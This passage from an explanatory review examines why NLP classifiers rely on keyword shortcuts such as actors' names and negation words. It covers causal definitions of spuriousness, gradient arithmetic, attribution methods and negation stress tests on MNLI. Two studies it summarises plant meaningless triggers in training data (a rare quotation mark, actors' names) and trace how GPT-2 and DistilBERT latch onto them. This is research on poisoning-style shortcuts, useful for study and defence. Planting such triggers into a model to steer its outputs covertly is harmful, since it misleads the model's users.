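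Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label, as with the names of a film's actors. Such correlations are fragile because opinions of an actor, or of pizza, vary between groups of reviewers far more than the meaning of "delicious" does. But word and label counts are not enough to establish that actors' names make no difference to the sentiment. Someone has to know that, and Eisenstein's main claim is that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such knowledge.

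Eisenstein admits that his account has trouble with negation. In the toy language, "wasn't" and "delicious" have the same status, because each predicts the label and changing either one changes it. Yet the link between negation and contradiction was one of the findings that first worried researchers. Eisenstein suggests that we might want each word to bear directly on only a few tasks. That would tie "delicious" to sentiment and "not" to no particular task, but he doesn't develop the idea.

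### Irrelevant words and insufficient ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by asking two questions about a word where Eisenstein asks one. They borrow two quantities from the study of causation:

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label changes when another word that fits the sentence replaces this one.
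- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts with neither the word nor the label. It is the probability that putting the word in produces the label.

They average a word's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) over the contexts in which it might occur, and define its spuriousness as 1 − PS. A spurious word with a low PN is irrelevant to the label, while one with a high PN is necessary but not sufficient for it.

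"Spielberg" is irrelevant to the sentiment label, since "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whoever made the film. "Not" can be necessary for determining an entailment label. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and a reader must know whether "not" is there to tell the label. But the word is not enough to establish a contradiction, since many hypotheses contain "not" and contradict nothing.

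Whether a word is necessary also depends on the sentence. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she "angrily remarked" that something will not work, the contradiction comes from "angrily" and would remain without "not". Even a film title can be necessary to the sentiment, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

Joshi and colleagues roughly estimated PN by masking features in 20 randomly chosen examples, having a language model fill the gaps with something else, and relabelling the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. Twenty examples are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between 0.8 and 0 is wide enough to show that replacing a negation changes the label more often than replacing the punctuation mark.

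The distinction changes what counts as an error. A model's output should not change when "Kevin" replaces "Spielberg", but a change may be correct when "also" replaces "not". The error with "not" is relying on it and ignoring the other words. Testing for that error requires keeping "not" and changing the words around it, which can introduce new difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. It got 93.6% of such pairs right in MNLI's development set, but 56.2% in HANS, a test set built to test such pairs. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar.

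Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, dispute that negation is necessary, calling it logically independent of the inference relation. The disagreement seems to come from two ways of removing a word. Joshi and colleagues replace only "not", which usually changes the sentence's meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model rewrite the sentence without negation words so that the relation stays the same. "The differential will not grow" could become "The differential will stay the same", which is still a contradiction. The contradiction depends on the meaning that "not" expresses, which can be conveyed without that word.

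### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to three words, the accounts give these results:

| Word | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in a review | Spurious | Spurious: it predicts the label, but changing it makes no difference | Spurious and irrelevant |
| "not" in an NLI hypothesis | Spurious | Not spurious in the causal sense, since changing it can change the label | Spurious but necessary |
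| "great" in a review | Spurious | Not spurious in the causal sense | Much less spurious, but not fully sufficient |

They agree only on "Spielberg".

The entry for "great" under Joshi and colleagues is an inference from their definitions. They give "the movie is brilliant" as an example of sufficiency, and "great" is nearly sufficient in a short sentence. But "a great disappointment" is not praise, and they concede that context can probably override any feature, which would make all features spurious to some degree. On a strict reading, then, their position is close to that of Gardner and colleagues.

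Both probabilities could also be low for "great" in long reviews, because replacing one "great" won't change the label of a review that praises a film for six paragraphs, and adding one won't change the label of a six-paragraph complaint. That would group "great" with "Spielberg". The better reason to separate the two words is that "great" contributes to the sentiment even when other words would have been enough. Ravuru and Srivastava take a similar view of sentiment words, which failed their causal test for shortcuts.

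"Not" is the hardest case because it correlates with contradiction partly through its meaning and partly through crowd workers' habit of negating the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the correlation as present in crowdsourced data but absent from text people write under more natural conditions. So a model should use "not", but the strength of the correlation in SNLI or MNLI is a poor guide to how much weight the word deserves.

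Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or was not one a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons. If "not" predicts a label only in crowdsourced data, the correlation fails to generalise, but "not" is still a cue a human would use, because people use negation all the time.

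Even a word that is good evidence can become a keyword shortcut if a model gives it too much weight. The classifier that misread the Spielberg review may have been swayed by the director's name, which is irrelevant to sentiment, or by "great", which does count as praise but should not have outweighed the complaint that followed.

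## Why do models learn to depend on these words?

Training adjusts each weight to lower the penalty on the training examples. Weighting a word that merely appears alongside a label can lower the penalty as much as weighting a word that expresses the label. Simple arithmetic is enough to show this for logistic regression on word counts.

### The first gradient step

Take an invented set of film reviews in which "enjoyable" occurs in 20 positive reviews and 2 negative ones, and "Spielberg" in 10 positive reviews and 1 negative one. To keep the sums short, suppose that each of these 33 reviews contains only one of the two words, once, and nothing else that affects the result. Let y be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let P be the classifier's probability that the review is positive. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With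 that penalty, one step of gradient descent changes the weight of word w by

Δθ_w = η Σ (yᵢ − Pᵢ) x_w,ᵢ

where η is the step size and x_w,ᵢ is the number of times the word occurs in review i. Reviews without the word drop out of the sum.

All weights start at zero, so P is 0.5 for every review. Each positive review containing the word pushes its weight up by 0.5, and each negative one pushes it down by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the first step gives

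"enjoyable": 0.1 × (20 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.90

"Spielberg": 0.1 × (10 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.45

"Enjoyable" gains more weight only because it is more common. If training continues, both weights settle at log 10 = 2.30, because each word appears in ten positive reviews for every negative one. A review with either word then gets P = 10/11, or 0.91. At that point, the ten positive Spielberg reviews each push the weight of "Spielberg" up by 0.09 and the negative one pushes it down by 0.91, so the weight stops changing.

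Only the negative review stops the weight of "Spielberg" from rising. Without that counterexample, the weight would keep growing, more and more slowly, for as long as training lasted. With six negative reviews instead of one, it would settle at log(10/6) = 0.51.

The formula doesn't depend on what a word means. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that updates to larger language models can't separate the part of the training signal that teaches the task from the part that is only correlated with it. They study personas and political slant, not keywords.

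In real reviews, many words contribute to the same P, and the error y − P scales the update to each word's weight. Once the name has raised P to 0.91 for a positive review, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09, so the other words in that review gain weight less than a fifth as fast as they did at the start. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that examples a neural network has already learned well have very small gradients, so nothing pushes the network to learn more features from them.

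A counterexample has the opposite effect. The negative Spielberg review has an error of 0.91, ten times that of each positive one. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) measured this imbalance in small transformers, the same type of network as BERT and GPT. Each input was a list of five whole numbers, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. By the end of training, counterexamples produced about 9 times as much gradient as the other examples in the simplest one-layer models and about 17 times as much in two-layer models. The same arithmetic as for "Spielberg" predicts a factor of 9, because the other examples outnumbered the counterexamples 9 to 1.

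In 23 of 30 runs, the two-layer models (with two attention heads) eventually got every counterexample in a separate test set right, though some later lost the ability. The simplest one-layer models never did. So a network with enough capacity can learn a shortcut first and then learn the real rule from the exceptions. The capacity required is less clear, because a one-layer model did best on one of the four tasks that Chou and Hoang tried. Adding numbers is also very different from reading reviews, so these results may not apply to sentiment models.

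### Are examples with biased words easier to learn?

Yanrui Du and colleagues looked for the same effect in fine-tuned encoders. They start from a word's biased degree, the share of the examples containing word w that have label c:

d(w, c) = |S(w, c)| / f_w

Here f_w is the number of training examples that contain the word, and |S(w, c)| is the number of those with label c. This is the same as p(l | w), except that it counts examples instead of occurrences. A word is biased if it has a biased degree of at least 0.8 and appears in at least three examples. An example is biased if it contains at least one biased word. They state these cut-offs for LCQMC, a set of 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, and also report counts for three other training sets.

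| Training set | Labels | Biased words | Biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC (Chinese question pairs) | 2 | 15,866 of 58,230 | 41.15% |
| SNLI | 3 | 1,261 of 42,567 | 4.84% |
| MNLI | 3 | 202 of 101,705 | 0.25% |
| ChnSentiCorp (Chinese reviews) | 2 | 4,956 of 35,274 | 95.11% |

The share of examples counted as biased depends partly on text length and the number of labels, so it doesn't show that MNLI has almost no keyword problem or that the Chinese reviews consist of little but keyword shortcuts. One biased word makes an example biased, so long texts nearly always qualify. If 3 in every 100 running words were biased, a 100-word review would have a 95% chance of containing one. Chance also produces more biased words when there are fewer labels. If labels are equally common, a word that occurs in three examples has the same label in all of them 1 time in 4 with two labels, but 1 time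 in 9 with three.

The NLI datasets also lower the count by pairing each premise with one hypothesis for each label, which spreads the premise's words evenly over the labels. An 80% cut-off also leaves out some of the best-known keywords, such as "never". Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction in MNLI, which means that roughly 59% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions. Yet words like this help a hypothesis-only classifier label more than half of MNLI correctly.

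Yanrui Du and colleagues tested how biased words affect models only on Chinese question matching, not on sentiment or NLI. They fine-tuned Chinese versions of BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa on LCQMC with the examples in random order, with the biased examples first, and with the biased examples last. When the biased examples came first, the training loss fell faster than in random order, rose slightly after the last biased example, and then fell again. When they came last, the loss fell more slowly until the models reached them and then fell faster. All three models behaved this way, so biased examples seem to be easier to learn.

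The biased examples may be easy for reasons other than the biased words. There are 11,145 words biased towards "different meaning" and 4,721 biased towards "same meaning", while 58% of all the pairs have the label "same meaning". If the biased examples have a different mix of labels from the rest, a model could lower its loss on them just by learning the mix, and the loss would jump when the mix changed. Biased words also tend to be rare, since a rare word reaches the 80% threshold easily. A rare word that appears in only one of two questions is good evidence that the questions differ in meaning. A fairer comparison would match biased and unbiased examples on label, length, word frequency and the number of shared words.

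### What LIME shows about the predictions

Yanrui Du and colleagues used LIME, a feature attribution method, to score how much each word in an input contributes to the model's output. LIME makes many copies of a text with different words left out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which words remain. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

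Biased words were among the four highest-scoring words about 80% of the time in LCQMC's test set and in DuQM, which was designed to be difficult. In OPPO, a set of questions from a phone maker's assistant, the figure was 68%. The question pairs average 9 to 11 words, so a word picked at random would be in the top four around 40% of the time. Biased words also ranked in the top four more often than words picked at random after removing stop words (such as "the" and "of"). But rare words are usually more informative about a question's meaning than common ones, so a careful reader would rely on many of the same words.

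They then asked whether a high-scoring biased word pulls the output towards its own label. Their measure, the tendency T, divides the number of examples to which the model gives label c by the number whose true label is c:

T_c = predicted(c) / true(c)

If 100 pairs differ in meaning and the model labels 107 pairs "different", T is 1.07. They computed T for all pairs containing a word biased towards c, then for only the pairs in which LIME ranks such a word first.

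When a biased word ranked first, T on DuQM was higher by an average of 7% for "different" and 6% for "same". On OPPO, it was 26% higher for "same", though this comes from only about 160 pairs per model. On the LCQMC test set, it was higher for "different" and almost unchanged for "same".

The exception was "different" on OPPO, where T fell by 0.02 to 0.05. Yanrui Du and colleagues suspected that word overlap was the cause, because models tend to label two questions "same" when they share many words and "different" when they share few. To reduce that influence, they looked only at pairs in which a few edits turn one question into the other. With at most one edit, T was 0.086 higher on average when a biased word ranked first. With up to five edits, the difference shrank to 0.022. These results fit their explanation that both shortcuts affect the output and that overlap can hide a keyword's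 effect.

However, T doesn't show that the keywords caused errors. With at most one edit, BERT's T for "different" was 0.74 over all the pairs and 0.83 over those where a biased word ranked first. BERT gave the label "different" too rarely in both groups, and came closer to the right number when it relied most on a biased word. Picking pairs by rank may also raise T by itself. If LIME's scores measure support for the label that the model chose, a word that favours "different" will rarely rank first when the output is "same".

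### Common words and simple rules

The formula for the first gradient step favours words that are common as well as lopsided. Mengnan Du, Varun Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, build an explanation of shortcuts on this combination. They rank words by local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together:

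LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

The three invented words used earlier to illustrate PMI, in 300,000 hypotheses, now come out in a different order.

| Word | Contradictions containing it | PMI | LMI × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 840 of 900 | 1.03 | 2.9 |
| "sitting" | 4,500 of 9,000 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| "hibernating" | 3 of 3 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

"Sitting" comes first because it is common, although only half of its occurrences are in contradictions. When the words for a label are sorted by LMI, a few have high values and a very long tail has values near zero. In MNLI, the top 5%, which Mengnan Du, Manjunatha and colleagues call the head, consists mostly of stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They claim that models rely mainly on the head and learn the more informative words in the tail poorly.

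They tested this with Integrated Gradients, another method of feature attribution. It starts from a blank input x₀ (here, vectors of zeros in place of the words), moves in m equal steps to the real input x, and averages the gradient of the output f along the way:

IG(x) = (x − x₀) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂x, with the gradient taken at x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀)

With enough steps, the scores add up to the change in output between the blank input and the real one. For a review in which "Spielberg" is the only word that counts, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.91, so the name gets a score of 0.41. (Mengnan Du, Manjunatha and colleagues reduce each word's vector of scores to its length, so their scores don't show which label a word favours.)

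For a BERT model trained on MNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the head in 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the top three words was in the head in 66.0%. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because head words make up far more than 5% of running text, so a word picked at random would often be one of them. The scores also measure only the final part of the model, which receives BERT's output vectors. By that stage, the vector for "not" already contains information about the words around it.

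The highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs, although MNLI's premises are usually longer than its hypotheses. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, so their writing habits show up there.

Mengnan Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also report that models learn "shortcut" examples first. They split MNLI into a shortcut half and a hard half. When the model trained on the shortcut half first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell when the hard half began. But they classed an example as a shortcut partly because the model gave it the same label, for similar reasons, after the first pass through the data as at the end of training. The split therefore puts examples that the model learned early into the shortcut half, so it is unsurprising that they were easy to learn.

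Their experiment with a planted shortcut is more convincing. They added an unusual form of double quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples, about 3% of the training data, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they put this meaningless mark on every hypothesis in a hard test set, the model labelled all of them "entailment", regardless of the rest of the text. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell only from 82.4% to 82.0%. But the mark was very rare in the original data, so there were few counterexamples to weaken its link to that label, and natural keywords usually have many.

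A rule about one word is also simpler than a rule about how words combine. The survey by Mengnan Du and colleagues describes how standard training favours simple features, which models pick up early. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn the average differences between classes and only later the relations between several features. Very early in training, a language model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words, and it soon learns which word tends to follow which. A sentiment classifier that learned in this order would pick up "good" before "not good".

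*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference for keywords by treating learning as compression. In this account, a learner favors the rule with the smallest total of two quantities: the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions of the labels. Suppose a keyword rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a rule that uses the meaning takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The keyword rule has the smaller total up to 12,250 examples, after which the meaning rule does. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple features to complex ones much as this theory predicts.

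On this account, more data can help even when the writers' habits stay the same. The share of counterexamples doesn't change, but their number grows until a better rule is worth learning. If a word had no counterexamples, more data of the same kind would never make the better rule worth learning.

The preference for simple features can vary with a network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks learned from collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which gave the label. Standard networks relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two, but changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input could shift the preference towards either picture. *Position* raises another possibility, that simple patterns are more frequent in the data people collect. These explanations are hard to tell apart for keywords, because single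 words are simple and some, such as "not" and "no", are also common.

### What pretraining changes

Logistic regression starts from zero, but an encoder has already learned a good deal about language before fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects what a model learns from the few examples that break a pattern. They tested word overlap, but the same question applies to keywords.

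Models were fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on HANS, where the premise and hypothesis share words whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
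| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models do better on HANS because of counterexamples in MNLI itself. MNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise but the label isn't "entailment". When Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap, accuracy on HANS fell. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance. Removing as many pairs at random didn't cause a similar drop. So pretraining seems to help models learn more from a few exceptions, but to help little when there are none.

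The exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Someone who stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving will therefore stop too early.

A few hundred exceptions aren't always enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for recognising paraphrases, has 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as questions in which two words have changed places. On a test set of such pairs, BERT-base scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without it. Even when Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs, the models had difficulty reaching 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% on HANS when trained on HANS examples. HANS uses a small number of sentence templates, which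 probably makes its exceptions easier to learn.

Ravuru and Srivastava removed suspected keyword cues from MNLI pairs by the rewriting method described earlier and measured how much the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT-base depended on 9 of the 10 cues they tested and RoBERTa-base on 6. Three of the cues that affected only BERT were cues for contradiction. Both models had the same fine-tuning data, so the correlations in a dataset don't alone determine what a model will depend on. RoBERTa's larger pretraining set is a likely reason for the difference, although its pretraining method also differs from BERT's.

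The pattern most strongly associated with a label didn't always have the most effect on the models. A word such as "always" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction, but removing the pattern had no reliable effect on either model. None of the 13 sentiment cues tested qualified as a shortcut, but those cues expressed sentiment themselves, so the result doesn't apply to names like "Spielberg".

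### Tracing a name through the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They cut the IMDB reviews down to two sentences each, then put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews (about 72), each always with the same label. After fine-tuning GPT-2, they tested it on reviews with different names in the actor's place.

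| Accuracy on | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Only the name differs between columns, so the name must be causing the change in accuracy. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the "wrong" name. Counterexamples weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Accuracy on reviews with the "wrong" name still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and a fifth of those had the other label.

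A transformer such as GPT-2 keeps a vector for each word or piece of a word and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at a single position. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching to find the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the activity of one part from one run into the other and measured how far the output moved between "positive" and "negative".

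Most of the direct effect came from three attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers, and one of them contributed far more than the other two. These heads attend strongly to the planted name and push the output towards its label at the end of the text, where the model gives its answer. The information they use comes mainly from the first MLP layer, which seems to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

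To check this, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the model reviews containing a neutral name and copied in only this route's activity from runs that used the name planted in negative reviews. This reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 11.4 points of the 16.6-point rise on negative ones, so the route accounts for more than half of the effect. Switching off the heads cut the average drop in accuracy caused by a "wrong" name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than a point.

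Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding on a label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at the name can't contain anything from later in the review, and in that sense the push towards a label ignores what follows. But that push is one of many contributions to the final answer, and more than half of the positive reviews with the "wrong" name were still classified correctly.

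The planted names also provided a check on the attribution methods, since the word responsible was known. LIME separated the planted names from neutral ones better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method that scores words by what the late attention heads take from them did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. These comparisons lend some support to the LIME results on Chinese question matching and give another reason for caution about the Integrated Gradients results on MNLI.

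Chou and Hoang saw a similar pattern in their number task. One-layer models that kept using the shortcut put almost all of their attention (0.99) on the largest number. In two-layer models with two heads, the share of attention on that number ended at 0.22 in runs that learned the real rule and 0.62 in the others. In both studies, a shortcut shows up as attention concentrated on a single item. It is an open question whether entailment models treat "not" the same way, because a negation changes the meaning of the words around it, while a name can be ignored without loss.

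## How do entailment models fail when a keyword appears out of context?

Putting "not" where it can't affect the answer tests whether an entailment model relies too heavily on the word. Naik and colleagues arrived at this test by reading a model's mistakes. They sampled 100 errors from each of MNLI's two development sections and sorted them by apparent cause. In 13% of the sampled errors from the matched section, a strong negation word such as "no" or "not" was present and the model output "contradiction" for a neutral or entailed pair. Another 29% involved word overlap. The model had output "entailment" for unrelated sentences that shared many words, or "neutral" for an entailment that shared few. The researchers could see no cause for 26%.

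Sorting errors by hand involves guesswork, because a "no" in a misclassified example may not have caused the error. Naik and colleagues therefore built large test sets in which they controlled the suspected cause.

### Adding a statement that is always true

Their method relies on a rule of logic. If T is a statement that is true whatever happens, then "h and T" is true exactly when h is true:

h ∧ T ≡ h

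Adding a statement that is always true to a hypothesis doesn't change whether a premise entails it, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. For the negation test, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent" became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". A model that treated every "not" as a sign of contradiction would label every pair a contradiction and score about 33%, the share of pairs that are contradictions.

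A keyword shortcut may explain only part of the accuracy that entailment models lose when a negation word is added out of context. In tests by Naik and colleagues, the best model's accuracy fell 34.7 points, from 74.2% to 39.5%, when the added phrase contained "not". It fell 27.0 points, to 47.2%, when the added phrase was "and true is true", which has no negation word and was meant to test what happens when the two sentences have fewer words in common.

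The other five models show the same pattern. (A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. CBOW just adds up the vectors of the words.)

| Model | MNLI, matched | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" | Difference between the two additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM (the best model) | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 7.7 |
| BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 5.9 |
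| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 4.2 |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 3.2 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 5.6 |
| CBOW | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 9.9 |

Only the 3 to 10 points in the last column can reasonably be attributed to the negation word, because the rest of the drop also occurs without one. Those points make up between a seventh and a half of each model's total drop. Even this may overstate the keyword's effect, since the negated phrase also adds the word "false" and is one word longer.

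CBOW has the largest difference, which makes sense because it ignores word order. It can't distinguish a "not" in "false is not true" from one that negates the main claim.

### Where the rest of the drop comes from

Naik and colleagues checked whether "not" pushed the models towards "contradiction". The models wrongly gave entailed and neutral pairs that label no more often on the negation test than on the original development set, but all of them wrongly output "neutral" more often. Naik and colleagues concluded that reducing the overlap between the sentences had a stronger effect than introducing a negation word.

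Comparing the negation set with the "and true is true" set would have been fairer than comparing it with the original set. A comparison with the original set could miss the effect of "not", because the extra words may push many outputs towards "neutral" while "not" pushes some of them back towards "contradiction". Still, the main finding of the negation test differs from what its name suggests.

Reduced word overlap plausibly causes much of the drop. Suppose a hypothesis has eight words, six of which also occur in the premise. Adding "and true is true" cuts the overlap from 75% to 50%, assuming none of the new words is in the premise. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) found that BERT and RoBERTa do worse on entailments when the sentences share few words, and called this tendency towards non-entailment a "reverse bias". The older models' errors are also mostly consistent with this explanation.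 On the "and true is true" test, the share of errors that were wrong "neutral" outputs rose from 33–39% to 74–86% for five of the six models.

The best model is the exception, since its figure rose only from 33% to 43%. It also lost far more accuracy than the others, so something besides overlap must have affected it. It may perform poorly on strange text. When Naik and colleagues left the hypothesis unchanged and added "and true is true" five times to the premise, its accuracy fell to 48.2%.

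People also find these sentences odd, but can usually still label them. Three annotators labelled samples of the altered pairs, and their labels matched the originals 91% of the time for "and true is true" and 85% of the time for the padded premises. Naik and colleagues report no such figure for the negation test. It would probably be similar, but the figure matters most for that test because a reader might wonder what "false is not true" is supposed to deny.

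They also retrained two models on the MNLI data plus a copy of every example with "and false is not true" added. The plain BiLSTM rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test, but scored only 49.0% when the test used a new phrase, "green is not red". It seems to have learned to ignore one particular string of words, since a model that had learned to disregard any irrelevant "not" should have done well with both phrases. The stacked BiLSTM reached only about 50% with either phrase, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 66.6%.

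### The same test on pretrained models

All six of those models predate BERT. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo fine-tuned the large versions of three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on MNLI and ran the same tests on them.

| Model | MNLI, matched | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" | Difference between the two additions |
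|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 3.9 |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 5.3 |

Pretraining raised the scores on every test but hardly reduced the drop. The three pretrained models lost 29 to 31 points on the negation test, more than most of the older models. As before, most of the loss also occurred without a negation word.

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that these models are fragile when an attack includes strong negation words, but their error figures suggest otherwise. On the negation test, BERT labelled 93% of the entailments "neutral" and XLNet 91%, so few could have been labelled "contradiction". (Aspillaga and colleagues don't say what these are percentages of, but as shares of all errors, they would imply more misread entailments than the test set contains.) RoBERTa instead labelled 85% of the neutral pairs "entailment",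 which neither a rule about "not" nor a loss of overlap predicts. Perhaps it gave too much weight to the added statement, which is true given any premise.

Overlap also seems to be an incomplete explanation for XLNet. Adding "and true is true" once to the end of the hypothesis lowered its accuracy by about 20 points, but when Aspillaga and colleagues added up to four more copies, accuracy climbed almost back to normal. Each copy lowers the overlap further, so if overlap were the full explanation, accuracy should have kept falling. XLNet may treat a single tautology as part of the claim but five in a row as noise. Padding the premise lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by less than 3 points, although it had badly hurt several of the older models.

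Aspillaga and colleagues also deleted the premises and asked the models to label the hypotheses alone. The transformers scored between 35.2% and 35.5% on the matched section, about what a model would get by always giving the most common label. A model that output "contradiction" whenever it saw "never" or "not" should have scored slightly higher, so this is evidence that the transformers were not using a keyword rule that ignores the premise. It is weaker evidence against a keyword rule that applies only when a premise is present, because the models had never seen an empty premise in training.

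Later models lose less on the negation test. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI dataset, reports that RoBERTa did clearly better than the older models on both tautology tests, and that training on ANLI was particularly useful for these tests. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Among those with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data, the best score on the negation test was 76.8%, still 14.4 points below that model's ordinary accuracy. The best score with "and true is true" was 83.1%. The 6-point gap between these two scores is about the same as in 2018, although they may come from different models.

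### Negation words in ordinary sentences

The tautology tests are a poor guide to how a model handles negation in normal prose, because people don't normally write "and false is not true". In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected MNLI pairs whose hypotheses already contain "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything". They balanced the set so that half the pairs were contradictions, and tested a recurrent network whose accuracy on MNLI as a whole was 69.8%.

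The network scored 70.5% on this set, but only 45.7% on the pairs that were not contradictions. If the halves are equal, its accuracy on the contradictions must have been

2 × 70.5% − 45.7% = 95.3%

One would expect a gap of 50 points from a model that leans heavily towards predicting "contradiction" when a sentence contains one of these words. Part of the gap may arise because an entailed sentence is probably harder to recognise when it contains a negation. But these sentences were written by people and contain no odd phrase to confuse the model, so the gap is better evidence of a negation shortcut than the larger drop on the stress test.

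Zhou and Bansal also showed that the two kinds of test measure different things. They added 500 examples with meaningless phrases like those in the stress test to the training data. Accuracy on the non-contradictions in their extended stress test rose from 38.7% to 65.8% because the network had learned to recognise the phrases, but accuracy on the non-contradictions with ordinary negation stayed at 45.7%.

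In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) wrote simple new sentences in which "not" has its normal meaning. They trained InferSent on SNLI, where it reached 84.8% accuracy, and tested it on comparisons. If the premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man", then "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" is a contradiction and "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" is an entailment. The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give them the same label and can get at most one of the two right.

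When the hypothesis only rearranged the premise's words, InferSent labelled nearly everything "entailment" and scored 50.4%. When one sentence had "more" and the other "less", it labelled nearly everything "contradiction" and again scored 50.4%. On the comparisons with "not" added, most of its outputs were "contradiction", and it scored 45.2%. This shift from "entailment" to "contradiction" is expected if the model uses "not" as a keyword shortcut, but the tautology tests did not show it.

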